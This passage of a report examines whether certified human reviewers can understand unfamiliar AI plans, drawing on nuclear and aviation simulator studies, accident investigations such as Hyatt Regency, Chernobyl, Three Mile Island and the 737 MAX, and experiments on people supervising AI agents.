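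The first emergency was a ruptured tube in a steam generator. In this type of reactor, hot radioactive water flows through thin tubes and boils separate, clean water into steam. When a tube breaks, radioactive water leaks into the clean side, where it normally sets off radiation alarms. The crew must find and isolate the leaking steam generator, then cool the reactor and lower its pressure. In the complicated version, a steam pipe broke at the same moment and the radiation readings failed without the crew's knowledge, so the usual sign of a ruptured tube never appeared.

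The second emergency was a total loss of feedwater, the water that replaces what boils away in the steam generators. Without it the steam generators dry out and stop removing heat from the reactor. The crew's last resort is "bleed and feed", which means opening relief valves to let hot water out of the reactor system and pumping cold water in.

| Task | Crews that failed, textbook version | Crews that failed, complicated version |
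|---|---|---|
| Identify and isolate the leaking steam generator | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Cool the reactor system quickly | 1 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Lower its pressure quickly | 1 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Start bleed and feed before the steam generators dry out | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Start it by then or within the next 25 minutes | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Because of simulator problems, only ten crews' results were usable for the second emergency. In the first, the complications made the leak much harder to find but hardly affected cooling or lowering the pressure. The crews' practised skills carried over well to the unfamiliar version, but their ability to work out what was happening did so much less. That is discouraging for certification, because the whole job of a reviewer of AI plans is to work out what is happening or what will happen, without operating anything.

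### A trigger that the gauges would never show

The procedure for the loss of feedwater calls for bleed and feed when the water level falls below 12% in two of the three steam generators. In the complicated version, two of the three gauges stuck slightly above 12% while the real level fell to zero. Only the third gauge could read below 12%, so a crew that waited for the written condition would never start bleed and feed.

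The crews also had reason to hope they wouldn't need bleed and feed. One pump was still running, and they could expect it to push water into the steam generators if they lowered the pressure there. But the degraded pump delivered less pressure than normal, so the steam generators would be empty before any water arrived.

To act in time, a crew had to distrust the gauges. Any operator knows that the water level must fall when water is boiling away and nothing replaces it, so a constant reading was evidence that the gauges were wrong. But the crew had to make that connection while faced with two plausible readings and trying to get the pump to work.

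Seven of the ten crews did not start bleed and feed before the steam generators dried out, although all ten had met that deadline in the textbook version. If the two versions were equally hard, seven differences all in the same direction would occur by chance about one time in 64.

However, none of the seven failed altogether. All started bleed and feed within 25 minutes of the steam generators drying out. Most of the analysts whose forecasts the study was testing had expected them to do worse at this stage. The researchers had also set stricter deadlines than safety studies usually do. No crew failed on the combined measure in ten attempts, but ten attempts are too few to show that failure is rare. If the true failure rate were 26%, all ten attempts would still succeed about one time in 20.

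It is less clear why the late crews recovered. They may have realised that the gauges were wrong. But the procedure also calls for bleed and feed when reactor pressure is high because heat is not being removed, and dry steam generators would tend to cause this. Some crews may have acted on this second trigger without realising that the gauges were wrong. In that case, their recovery is evidence more for good procedures and the continuing supply of new information from the plant than for understanding.

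The researchers saw some operators follow procedures literally even when this worked against goals they understood well, such as waiting for the situation to get worse so that it would meet a written condition. The researchers suggest people do this under stress to reduce mental effort. Reviewers could do the same with a checklist for AI plans. If the rule is to refuse a plan when two lines exceed their limits, a reviewer may approve a plan that overloads one line and relies on a doubtful reading for another.

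False information had an even starker effect in the ruptured-tube emergency. The crews had used a relief valve to lower the pressure, and it stayed partly open after they tried to close it. They had five minutes to order a second valve closed to block the leak. The position indicator correctly showed the relief valve as open for seven crews, and all seven gave the order in time. It wrongly showed the valve as closed for the other seven, and none of them gave the order in time. A better licence would not obviously have helped those seven crews, and neither would a test with questions drawn from the same display. An examiner would have had to ask what else the crews would see if the indicator were wrong.

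### How well experts predicted the failures

An organisation might rely on certificates most of the time and test reviewers only on plans that experts expect to be difficult. The Halden study roughly tests this idea, because teams of analysts predicted how likely crews were to fail at each task. The analysts knew what would go wrong in each scenario, but an organisation usually doesn't know that about a novel plan.

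The experts were fairly good at picking out the hardest tasks but tended to underestimate how many crews would fail at them. Even after the researchers set aside the highest and lowest estimates, the rest differed by a factor of about 30 to 100 for the ruptured tube and about 10 for the loss of feedwater. Expert judgement of difficulty therefore seems useful for deciding which plans to test first, but it is a weak reason to skip a test.

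A follow-up study at a US plant simulator gave similar results with only four crews. In one scenario, a pump appeared to be delivering its full flow of feedwater, but the water was escaping through an open valve that had no indicator in the control room. All four crews started bleed and feed in time, so licensed operators can respond correctly despite a misleading reading. A steam generator tube then ruptured, partly hidden by the crews' recovery from the first problem, and three of the four crews failed to isolate it and control the pressure in time. No crew failed in three runs of an ordinary tube rupture, but the two cases are not directly comparable because crews had about 40 minutes in the complicated one and two to three hours in the ordinary one.

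The most difficult US scenario began with the failure of an electrical panel. The alarms kept the crews busy while the pumps that circulate reactor coolant lost the water protecting their seals. The crews had to stop those pumps and start another one before the seals overheated. All four crews failed to do this. They may have known how to protect the seals, but they had to notice a second problem unrelated to the first. A reviewer could similarly miss one dangerous dependency in an AI plan with forty routine switching operations.

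### What crews worked out without a procedure

The most favourable evidence for licensed crews comes from an earlier US experiment. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, analysed 38 simulator runs at two nuclear plants. Up to 11 crews from each plant took part during their regular retraining. They included both on-shift and staff crews, so the participants were reasonably representative of the people who ran those plants.

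Operators in an emergency follow detailed written procedures, and some people in the industry thought they only needed to read and carry out the steps. Roth and colleagues designed emergencies in which that would not be enough. In one pair of these emergencies, reactor coolant leaked into a low-pressure system meant for cooling the reactor after shutdown. At the first plant, a step told the crews to find and isolate the leak but did not say how. At the second, a relevant procedure existed, but the instructions for moving between procedures did not always lead crews to it. The procedure also gave no guidance on part of the problem, because the leak had spread into another cooling system.

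Most crews looked for the source themselves, using plant diagrams and alarm printouts. To trace water in the wrong place back to its origin, they had to understand how the systems connect. They also had to understand the purpose of the procedures well enough to notice when they were going in a loop and choose another route that led to the necessary action sooner.

The other pair of emergencies combined a loss of feedwater with a leaking relief valve. The crews were deliberately cooling the plant to restore the water supply, and cooling also lowers the pressure in the reactor system. The procedures gave them no help with the leak, and to detect it they had to judge whether the cooling explained everything they saw. A majority recognised that it did not, which required a sense of how far the cooling should have lowered the pressure, not just the knowledge that it would.

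In one version the crews restored the feedwater, and the rules then sent them back to an earlier procedure. Some of its steps would have cut off the cooling again. Most crews recognised that these steps did not suit the situation and should not be followed. This was the closest the experiments came to reviewing a plan, because the crews had a written sequence from a trusted source and had to predict what a step would do in the current circumstances and refuse it if necessary. However, they had restored the feedwater themselves and could easily see what the steps would undo, an advantage that a reviewer of AI plans may lack.

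The crews did worse in the other version, which required a judgement call. A note in the procedure allowed them to start a safety system if conditions deteriorated. Starting it would deal with the effects of the leaking valve but might delay the return of feedwater. Most crews did not realise that the decision was theirs, and few showed signs of weighing the two goals. Most let conditions deteriorate to a point where the procedure was more explicit, which may have been defensible. An organisation that gives a reviewer the power to refuse a plan should therefore make sure she knows when to consider using it.

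In each emergency, at least one crew had trouble finding the source of the problem and taking the right action. Roth and colleagues put the share of crews that had such trouble at about 10%. This is much lower than Halden's seven failures in ten, but the Halden figure counts missed deadlines, whereas Roth and colleagues judged whether crews understood the situation and dealt with it.

The results support a moderate view of certification. Most licensed crews could reason through situations that their instructions did not cover, because they understood the plant and not just the instructions. But the crews that got into trouble had been licensed and retrained under the same system, and nothing in their credentials set them apart. In the restored-feedwater emergency, two crews at first blamed cooling for symptoms caused by a leaking valve. Asking them whether cooling explained the whole fall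 in pressure would probably have exposed the mistake, but the examiner would have had to know to ask, as with the flawed journal papers.

The crews also had four or five members, including a supervisor and a technical adviser. Roth and colleagues describe cases in which the crew could understand what was happening only by combining what different members had seen. An organisation that asks a certified engineer to approve an AI plan alone should not expect her to do as well as a full control-room crew.

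The grid engineer may also need more time than the approval process allows. In earlier, smaller exercises with crews of training instructors, Roth and others noticed that people did most of their independent reasoning when the procedures made few demands on them. The engineer could easily spend her twenty minutes on a plan confirming that each step is permitted, and have no time left to consider whether the whole sequence makes sense.

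### Training people on varied emergencies

If predictable drills produce narrow skills, airlines and plants could make their training less predictable. Researchers in the Netherlands tested this with 20 airline pilots, split mostly at random into two groups of ten. The pilots flew a simulated twin-propeller light aircraft that few of them knew well. Each made 14 practice runs, about half an hour of flying in all, and dealt with a failed engine or a failed rudder.

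Both groups practised the same kinds of failure. One group knew beforehand what would fail and repeated nearly identical runs before moving on to the next problem. The other group knew only that something would go wrong at first. For this group, the researchers mixed the types of failure and varied the wind, the timing and which engine failed.

The pilots then took off from a different airport. During this flight, the right engine gradually lost more than half its power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. With uneven thrust, the aircraft becomes harder to control as it slows down, so a normal landing approach was dangerous. The pilots had practised managing uneven thrust but had never had to land with it. They could keep their speed up, make a steeper approach with little power, or reduce power on the good engine.

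Nine of the ten pilots with varied training landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable training. Of the other eight pilots with predictable training, four lost control in the air and four landed elsewhere. By a standard calculation, the 95% interval for the 70-point difference runs from about 27 to 86 points. Even a 27-point gain would be large for half an hour of practice.

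The flight data support the explanation that varied training improved understanding. As the aircraft slowed to the critical speed of 80 knots, pilots with varied training averaged 19% of full throttle on the good engine, while those with predictable training averaged 56%. Three pilots in the predictable group added power after losing control, which made the problem worse. The pilots with varied training also found the events easier to understand. Three pilots in the varied group had happened to lose control during practice, which may have taught them something extra, but the difference between the groups was still statistically significant without them.

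The group that did better on the surprise flight had generally taken longer to identify failures in training, because nobody had told its members what to expect. An instructor who judged by speed in practice could have concluded that the predictable drills were working better. An organisation that judges its reviewers by how fast they process familiar plans could make the same mistake.

The researchers also gave both groups a surprise unrelated to uneven thrust, in which the airspeed indicator gradually began to read too low. Pilots with varied training took an average of 118 seconds to identify the problem correctly and the others took 136, but the difference was not statistically significant and could easily be chance with so few people. The varied practice seems to have taught pilots how uneven thrust works, and there is no clear sign that it made them better at handling surprises in general.

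Redesigned training does not always produce such a large effect. In a study for US regulators, TNO (2022), a Dutch research organisation, compared two ways of training pilots to handle a stall. One group tended to be better at telling stalls from other events, and the other tended to lower the nose more firmly in a surprise stall. The researchers found few other differences in performance. They also warned that practising at one's own pace may be poor preparation for events whose pace the pilot cannot control. A reviewer who trains on AI plans without a time limit and then has to approve one in twenty minutes could have the same difficulty.

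### Could a certificate cover novelty?

A certifying body could apply the Dutch results by requiring varied training and by examining candidates on combinations of problems they had never practised. The scores would be direct evidence of how people perform on unfamiliar combinations, which an examination on standard drills does not provide. For grid engineers, examiners could arrange familiar switching operations in unfamiliar sequences and ask candidates which sequences would overload a line.

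This would make a certificate worth more, but it would be hard to run. Each scenario is a surprise only once, since candidates talk to one another. Examiners would need several scenarios per candidate, because success on one case predicts success on the next poorly. They would also need to know how to measure the ability they were certifying. *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* (Hancock, Cruit and colleagues, 2022), a research review for the FAA, noted a gap in how people assess resilience, roughly the ability to adapt and recover, during unexpected airline events.

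Hancock and colleagues also argue that "if this, then that" checklists will become less adequate as automation increases, because an advanced aircraft can get into more states than anyone can list. They expect the remaining surprises to become rarer and less like one another. If so, the past surprises that examiners use to build scenarios will be a poorer guide to future ones. AI planners may cause the same problem sooner, since they can produce new combinations every day.

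None of the redesigns tested in these experiments extends to plans based on unfamiliar principles. The stuck gauges, leaking valves and uneven thrust were new combinations of known parts, which people who understood reactors or aircraft could in principle work out. The experiments therefore show that certified people can have serious difficulty even when the underlying principles are familiar, but they don't show how much more difficulty unfamiliar principles would cause.

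### Operating a plant and approving a plan

The crews in these experiments were operating a machine, whereas a reviewer decides whether someone else's plan should go ahead. Some of the differences favour the reviewer. She usually has a written plan to read, the power to ask questions and no alarms sounding. She can also refuse a plan she doesn't understand, while a crew in an emergency has to act.

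Other differences make the reviewer's task harder than the operator's. A plant keeps producing evidence, so an operator who misunderstands it may get another chance, as the slower Halden crews did, whereas a reviewer may decide only once, before anything has happened. False readings misled some Halden crews even though a gauge shows only one number. An AI planner can supply a complete explanation of why all is well.

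The crews' failure rates don't carry over directly to reviewers of AI plans. The researchers at Halden chose plausible but rare combinations of faults, and they warn against treating the difficulties they saw as common in real plants. Many unfamiliar AI plans would presumably be easier to understand than a loss of feedwater with stuck gauges. The experiments also had no condition in which crews had to pass a test on the situation before acting, so they cannot show how many of the mistakes a plan-specific test would have prevented.

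Researchers could use the same simulators to learn whether testing crews' understanding of a plan reduces unsafe approvals. They could give licensed crews a written plan for an unusual reactor test, hide a dangerous dependency in it for some crews, and ask whether the plan should go ahead. Half the crews would first have to predict what certain steps would do, and researchers would check their predictions against the simulator. Some plans would have to be sound, so that researchers could tell whether the prediction test made crews reject more plans in general. If the prediction test cut unsafe approvals from 70% to 20%, researchers would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the effect with about 24 crews, each reviewing one flawed plan, half with the test and half without. Two plants made close to that number of crews available to Roth and colleagues.

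## Accident investigations of qualified people and unfamiliar plans

Simulators leave out many of the pressures on a real approval, such as a late contractor, a low fee or a manager who wants the job finished tonight. Accident investigators see these pressures, and they often have years and legal powers to establish who knew what. Some of their reports also cover the approval of a plan before anyone carries it out, which the simulator experiments left out.

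| Case | Who was qualified | What was unfamiliar | What they approved or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyatt Regency walkways, 1981 | Two licensed structural engineers | A changed way of hanging the walkways | Approved the fabricator's drawings |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | The plant's operators and engineers | A turbine test at far lower power than planned | Went ahead with the changed test |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Licensed reactor operators | A leak that made a water gauge rise | Cut back the emergency cooling |
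| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Pilots with a 737 type rating | An automatic function missing from their manuals | Flew after training that the regulator had approved |
| Florida International University bridge, 2018 | The designer, but not fully the reviewer | An unusual concrete truss | The reviewer endorsed the design |
| United Airlines 232, 1989 | An airline crew | Loss of all hydraulic power | Improvised a way to steer |

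### A changed connection in a hotel

On 17 July 1981, two walkways above the lobby of the Hyatt Regency Hotel in Kansas City collapsed, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. Missouri disciplined the structural engineers. In the appeal ruling, *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors*, Judge Smith (1988) described how they came to approve a change without checking it.

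Jack Gillum, the engineering firm's president, put his professional seal on the drawings, and Daniel Duncan directed the work. Both held Missouri licences. In their design, steel rods ran from the atrium roof through the fourth-floor walkway and down to the second-floor walkway beneath it. The steel fabricator had trouble making this and proposed two sets of rods instead, one to hang the upper walkway from the roof and another to hang the lower walkway from the upper one.

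If each walkway puts a load W on a connection, the upper connection in the original design passes W into the rod. In the new design, that connection also holds up the lower walkway, so it carries W + W = 2W.

When a technician at the firm asked about the change, Duncan replied that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept". The firm's procedures required a detailed check of connections like this one, but Duncan and Gillum approved the fabricator's drawings without doing one. Duncan later testified that he had meant the fabricator to design the connection. The fabricator had taken the engineers' drawings to mean that the connection was already designed.

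This was a new combination of known parts, and a structural engineer could have worked out the doubled load in minutes. A plan-specific test with a question about the load now on the upper connection would probably have exposed the fault. Duncan presumably had the skill to answer but had not applied it, like the code reviewers who found a flaw only after a warning.

The wording of the question would have mattered. According to Smith, an architect did ask whether the new arrangement was sound, and Duncan said it was, an answer he could give without any calculation. When part of the atrium roof collapsed during construction, the owner paid the firm to check the whole atrium, and Gillum promised to look at every connection in the hotel. The firm checked only the roof steel but reported that the walkways were satisfactory.

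The connection in the original drawings also fell short of the city's building code, so an examiner would have needed to ask how strong the connection was as well as how much load it carried.

The state revoked both men's licences. The threat of losing a licence is a real advantage of certification, because it gives reviewers an extra reason to be careful. It didn't help here, perhaps because Duncan never thought he was taking a risk.

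### The test at Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986 during a test of its turbine. Engineers wanted to know whether a turbine that had lost its steam would keep spinning long enough to power essential pumps in a blackout. The plant had run similar tests in 1982, 1984 and 1985.

The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) combines an assessment by the agency's safety advisers with a Soviet state commission's report. The commission thought it was wrong to treat the test as purely electrical, because the test changed the power supply to essential systems and interfered with protective ones. It thought the test should have needed approval from the reactor's designers and the regulator, but the rules let the plant's managers proceed without asking them. The World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events* adds that the test team and the staff responsible for reactor safety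 did not exchange information properly.

People still disagree about how bad the written plan was. The commission considered its safety measures unsatisfactory but found nothing wrong with the plan as such. It blamed the developers' ignorance of how the reactor would behave. An article in Nuclear Engineering International argues that staff had taken all the necessary measures, although the plan's section on safety "did look blank".

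The operators did not carry out the plan as written, which called for the reactor to produce 700 megawatts of heat. The regional grid controller asked for a delay, and that night the power fell to about 30 megawatts. The operators could raise it only to 200 megawatts, and they ran the test anyway.

At that power the reactor was unstable. Water absorbed some of the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction, so when water turned to steam the reaction sped up, which made more steam. To keep the power up, the operators had withdrawn almost all the control rods. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods went back in, but because of a design flaw each one first pushed water out of the bottom of the core, which briefly sped up the reaction there. The IAEA's advisers thought this was probably decisive, although they did not claim to be certain what started the surge.

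If an examiner from the plant had asked the operators at one in the morning what the emergency shutdown would do, they would have answered that it would stop the reactor, and the examiner would have marked that correct. Engineers at another plant, Ignalina in Lithuania, had discovered the flaw in the shutdown system in 1983. The chief designer announced that he would restrict the withdrawal of control rods, but he never did, and the operators did not know of the danger. An examiner from the design organisation could have asked about the flaw, but one from the plant probably could not have.

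A simpler question, about how many control rods remained in the core, might have worked. The rules required shutting down the reactor if the equivalent of only 15 remained, and a calculation after the accident found that the equivalent of eight remained just before the test. The operators probably didn't know this, because the computer that calculated the figure was 50 metres from their console and took 10 to 15 minutes. If they had needed to state the figure before continuing, they would have had to stop and find out.

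But knowing the figure might not have been enough. The previous morning it had dropped to 13.2, and the staff kept the reactor running for hours. They had some reason to distrust the calculation, which left out 12 of the rods, but the rules contained no instruction to carry on.

A test on the original plan would have been out of date by then. The IAEA's advisers criticised the staff for changing the conditions on the spot, and wrote that a test should stop until someone has properly evaluated any change. AI plans need a similar rule under which a reviewer's approval lapses if the plan departs from the conditions on which an examiner tested her. This rule would also have covered the Hyatt's second set of rods.

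### Three Mile Island and the trained rule

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators cut their flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) concluded that the core would not have been damaged if the operators had not cut the flow.

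The operators were applying a rule from their training that the pressurizer must not fill with water, which they called "going solid". The pressurizer, the tank the valve sat on, normally holds both water and steam so that the steam can cushion changes in pressure. A high water level in the tank usually also means that the reactor has plenty of water. But with the valve open at the top of the tank, water rose towards the opening while the reactor was running short. The operators wrongly concluded from the gauge's accurate reading of the tank that the reactor had enough water.

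The crew were well certified by the standards of the time. The plant's candidates scored above the national average on the NRC's examinations, and its training programme met the NRC's standard. But a candidate could fail the section on emergency procedures and still pass on their average score. The training simulator could not reproduce the combination that misled the crew, in which the water level rose while the pressure fell.

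The event was new to the operators, but valves of this kind had already stuck open nine times at plants from the same manufacturer. In one case, at the Davis-Besse plant in 1977, operators made much the same mistake, but the reactor was at only 9% power and they closed off the leak after about 20 minutes. Engineers at the manufacturer and at another utility, and an official at the NRC, had identified the danger more than a year before the accident, but nobody passed clear instructions on to the operators.

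Any of those three people could have asked what it means when the level rises and the pressure falls. An ordinary examiner might not have known the answer, since the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found the same lack of understanding at the NRC, the utility and its suppliers. There was also no written plan to examine anyone on, and little time for an exam.

The operators mistakenly overrode a correct automatic response. Refusing a proposal does little harm when there are others to choose from, as in Drexler's open agency model, but interrupting a correct emergency response can be disastrous. If AI systems act in emergencies and people can stop them, an organisation needs to count wrong refusals as well as unsafe approvals.

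Many of the reforms that followed strengthened certification. Before the accident, operators qualified through written and oral examinations, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Worker Training*. Afterwards, the NRC decided to add a simulator test to the licence examination. In 1980 it also began to require 70% on each part of the written examination, as well as 80% overall. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island* notes that the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations within nine months of the accident.

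Plants also rewrote their emergency procedures so that operators could respond to symptoms, such as falling pressure, without first identifying the cause. The change was sensible because certified people will sometimes misread a situation.

### A function the pilots had not heard of

The people who set the limits of a qualification can be missing a fact, as happened with the 737 MAX. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. The FAA, which decides how much differences training pilots need, agreed that a computer course was enough.

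The MAX had a new function called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail if a sensor showed the nose too high. At Boeing's request, the FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing had meanwhile extended it to low speeds and made it much more powerful. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived an FAA group about this change. That group was responsible for the training decision.

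In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight and an Ethiopian Airlines flight. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would treat unwanted MCAS movements as a runaway stabiliser, a fault they already knew, and switch off the motor that moves the tail. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption had left out the other warnings that a bad sensor would set off. The pilots had trained for a similar fault, but not amid such confusing alarms.

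Their general competence sometimes carried over. Indonesian investigators found that MCAS had misfired on the same Lion Air aircraft the day before the crash. That crew, with help from a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off the motor and completed the flight. The next crew did not switch it off. Both crews held type ratings for the aircraft, so the ratings could not have shown which crew would cope.

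Testing the pilots on the MAX would not have helped if the questions came from the manual. The manual left out MCAS, so pilots asked to list everything that could move the tail would have left it out too, and an examiner with the same manual would have given them full marks. A test would have been more useful when the FAA was approving the training. Its evaluators could have asked to fly the simulator with a failed sensor and explain each movement of the tail. Engineers outside the group seeking approval would have had to tell them which failures to try.

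In 2020 the FAA required pilots to train on MCAS in a simulator before they could fly the MAX again. This added MCAS to what the certificate covered, but only after two accidents had made the need clear.

### A reviewer without the right qualification

Qualifications still matter, as the collapse of a pedestrian bridge at Florida International University in Miami illustrates. The collapse killed six people on 15 March 2018. The bridge was an unusual concrete truss, still under construction above a road that remained open to traffic. The NTSB found that the design firm, FIGG, had underestimated the load on a joint at one end of the main span and overestimated the joint's strength.

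Florida required an independent review of the design, but the firm that did it, Louis Berger, did not find the error. The NTSB criticised the firm's qualifications, because it lacked the state's approval to work on complex concrete bridges. The NTSB also criticised the scope of the review, which covered the finished bridge but not the joints between members or the stage of construction at which the main span stood alone. The span collapsed at that stage, and the failure began at a joint.

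A plan-specific test could have exposed the gap in the review, because the reviewers had no analysis of how much force the joint had to withstand before the rest of the bridge was in place. But someone would first have had to recognise that the joints and the construction stages needed checking. A properly qualified reviewer would have been more likely to recognise this, and might have insisted on a wider review.

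The case doesn't show how much difference the qualification would have made. FIGG made the original error even though it was qualified and experienced. A qualified reviewer who agreed to the same narrow scope would not have checked the joint either.

A later plan received no independent review. After large cracks appeared near the joint, FIGG decided to retighten steel bars inside the adjoining member. On the morning of the collapse, its engineers told a meeting that the cracks were not a safety concern, and workers were tightening the bars when the bridge fell. The NTSB criticised the failure to have this plan independently reviewed and the failure of everyone involved to close the road. An examiner could have asked what had caused the cracks and what tightening the bars would do to the joint without completely understanding the design. Without good answers to both questions, the sound decision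 was to stop work and close the road.

### Steering with the engines

United Airlines Flight 232 provides some of the best evidence for the opposite view, that competence can extend well beyond training. On 19 July 1989, the tail engine of a DC-10 broke apart over Iowa, and the fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems, so the pilots could no longer move the surfaces that steer the aircraft. They had no procedure for this because the designers had considered it practically impossible.

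The crew found that they could still steer roughly with the two remaining engines. More thrust on one side turned the aircraft towards the other, and changing the thrust on both made it climb or descend. A DC-10 instructor among the passengers came forward to work the throttles. About 44 minutes after the engine failed, they reached the runway at Sioux City. The aircraft broke up on landing, but 184 of the 296 people on board survived.

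The NTSB later had DC-10 pilots attempt the same landing in a simulator. It concluded that training crews for such a landing was not practical, and that this crew's performance "greatly exceeded reasonable expectations". A plan-specific test would not have been useful, because the crew had to invent their plan during the emergency and could not wait for approval.

The crew had advantages that a reviewer of AI plans will usually lack. They could quickly see how the aircraft responded each time they moved a throttle, and they had half an hour or more to learn from this feedback. Four experienced pilots shared the work. Pilots also know that uneven thrust turns an aircraft, so the crew were applying familiar physics in a new combination.

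Two other crews had different results. In 1985, a Japan Airlines 747 lost its hydraulics and most of its vertical tail. Its pilots flew it with engine thrust for about half an hour before it crashed, killing 520 people. In 2003, a cargo crew landed safely at Baghdad after a missile disabled their hydraulics. The damage differed in each case, so three flights can't show how often qualified crews would succeed.

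Before the pilots in this accident solved a problem nobody had trained them for, qualified maintenance staff had failed at a much more routine task. They missed a fatigue crack in a fan disk, a defect they were trained to look for, and the crack later caused the engine to break apart. The NTSB believed inspectors could have found it at the disk's last overhaul.

### What accident reports leave out

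Investigators mostly study approvals that went wrong, so their reports can't be used to calculate how often reviewers approve unsafe plans. Famous accidents are an even narrower selection. Suppose certified reviewers approve 10,000 unfamiliar plans and ten end in accidents, while uncertified reviewers approve 100 and five end in accidents. Two thirds of the accident reports would involve certified reviewers, even though only one in 1,000 of the plans they approved ended in an accident, compared with one in 20 for uncertified reviewers.

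Hindsight also makes faults look more visible than they were. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of little-known events. Those who were also told an outcome judged that it had been more likely than the others did. Anyone who reads the Hyatt case already knows which connection failed, and can easily think of the question Duncan should have been asked.

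An examiner in 1979 would have had to choose that question without knowing which connection would fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hotel has 200 different connections and one has a fatal flaw. An examiner who asks about ten at random has a 5% chance of including the flawed one. If he chooses his ten from the 12 whose failure would bring down a whole structure, the chance rises to 83%. How well a plan-specific test works therefore probably depends heavily on how the examiner chooses the questions. The Hyatt engineers already had a procedure for identifying connections that needed a detailed check, so the case for a test there doesn't rest on hindsight alone.

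Investigators can also be wrong about what people did. The first report on Chernobyl by the IAEA's advisers, in 1986, relied on Soviet experts who blamed the operators almost entirely. It stated that safety procedures forbade continuous operation below 700 megawatts. In 1992 the IAEA acknowledged that no such rule had existed, although there should have been one, and that several other supposed violations were not violations. It shifted much of the emphasis to the reactor's design, but still called some of the operators' actions ill judged.

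Anatoly Dyatlov, who supervised the test as the plant's deputy chief engineer, argued in *Why INSAG has still got it wrong* (1995) that even that version was inaccurate. He had an obvious interest in clearing his name, but he also knew the control room better than most of his critics. Experts took six years to decide which rules applied, so nobody should be very confident about what one extra question would have achieved that night.

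Near misses help correct the selection, because they include mistakes that luck kept harmless, such as the one at Davis-Besse. Sound approvals are much harder to count. The court's account of the Hyatt case describes a change that Duncan approved without checking, but gives no count of the changes he checked properly during his career.

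## Experiments that test understanding of an AI's plan or actions

Unlike accident investigators, experimenters can count sound approvals as well as unsafe ones and ask everyone the same questions about the same plan. Researchers have recently run such experiments on people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out a task by operating other software. The results depend a good deal on what a researcher accepts as evidence of understanding.

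### Describing, predicting and finding a fault

An examiner can ask a reviewer to describe a plan, predict what would happen if a condition changed, or find a fault the examiner planted.

| Test | Example for the grid engineer | What a correct answer requires | How she could pass without understanding the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Which substations does the plan split, and in what order? | Reading the plan | Repeat its wording |
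| Prediction | If the switch in step four jams, which line overloads? | Working out how the steps and the grid affect one another | Guess, or rely on what usually happens |
| Fault-finding | Does this copy of the plan contain a dangerous change, and if so, where? | Noticing a change and recognising the danger | Spot a clumsy alteration |

Description questions are the easiest to write and mark because the answers are in the text. They can be used to detect a reviewer who never opened the plan. But the engineer could recite every switching step and still not know why the sixth has to come before the seventh.

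A reviewer can't copy the answer to a prediction question from the plan, because the plan describes only what should happen if all goes well. The examiner can't either, so he needs a simulator or some other way to find the correct answer.

Fault-finding is closest to the reviewer's job, which is to stop bad plans. But a reviewer who expects a planted fault will look harder than usual, as the code reviewers did after a warning. Finding the planted fault also doesn't show that she would have found a real one elsewhere in the plan. The examiner has to include some unaltered plans, or a reviewer could pass by objecting to everything. He also has to make sure that nobody carries out an altered plan.

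### People who could list the steps but missed the fault

*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined description questions with fault-finding. Twenty regular users of AI agents watched an agent do office tasks, such as screening job applicants or sorting news articles, and judged whether it had succeeded. In some sessions they had a chat window with a progress list and the results. In others they could also open a workflow diagram, with a box for each step and lines showing what information passed between steps.

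| Measure | Chat only | Chat and workflow diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Main steps that people recalled | 78% | 94% |
| Correct answers about how the agent did the task | 57% | 82% |
| Own rating of their understanding, out of 5 | 3.88 | 4.47 |
| Sessions in which they judged the work correctly | 7 of 23 | 15 of 23 |

With the chat window alone, people recalled most of the steps, and about 95% of the steps they listed were right. But they recognised faulty work in fewer than a third of the sessions. Many of the people who missed the fault would probably have passed a test on the steps alone.

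How much the diagram helped depended on the fault. In one task, the user's instructions had swapped the destinations of two groups of news articles. The diagram showed the swap, and five of the six people who had it caught the error, compared with one of six who had only the chat. In another task, the agent accepted a job applicant's fictional location as European. Three of six people caught that with the diagram and two of six without it, since a diagram of how information moves doesn't show whether the information is true. An engineer with an excellent diagram of the switching sequence could miss that the wind forecast behind it was wrong.

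People judged correctly in 17 of the 23 sessions in which they compared sources, for example by checking the original instructions against the results, but in only one of the ten in which they looked at the results alone. One participant who missed a fault compared the task to reading a bank statement, where "you assume the summary is correct without checking each entry". The people who compared sources may simply have been more careful. Still, an examiner could make everyone compare sources by asking which part of the original request each step of a plan is supposed to satisfy.

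The experiment's main weakness is that every piece of work in it contained an error. As with the training of journal reviewers, the results therefore can't show whether the diagram made people more discerning or just more suspicious. The agent had also finished its work, so people could inspect the results, which someone approving a plan can't do. The diagram might help with plans too, but the researchers didn't test that.

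### A test built on prediction

Lumbroso proposes a two-part reconstruction test that relies on prediction. It starts from a written record of an AI agent's decision. The record lists the options, the recommendation, the reasons, the agent's confidence, and a "falsifier", meaning the condition under which the agent would have chosen differently.

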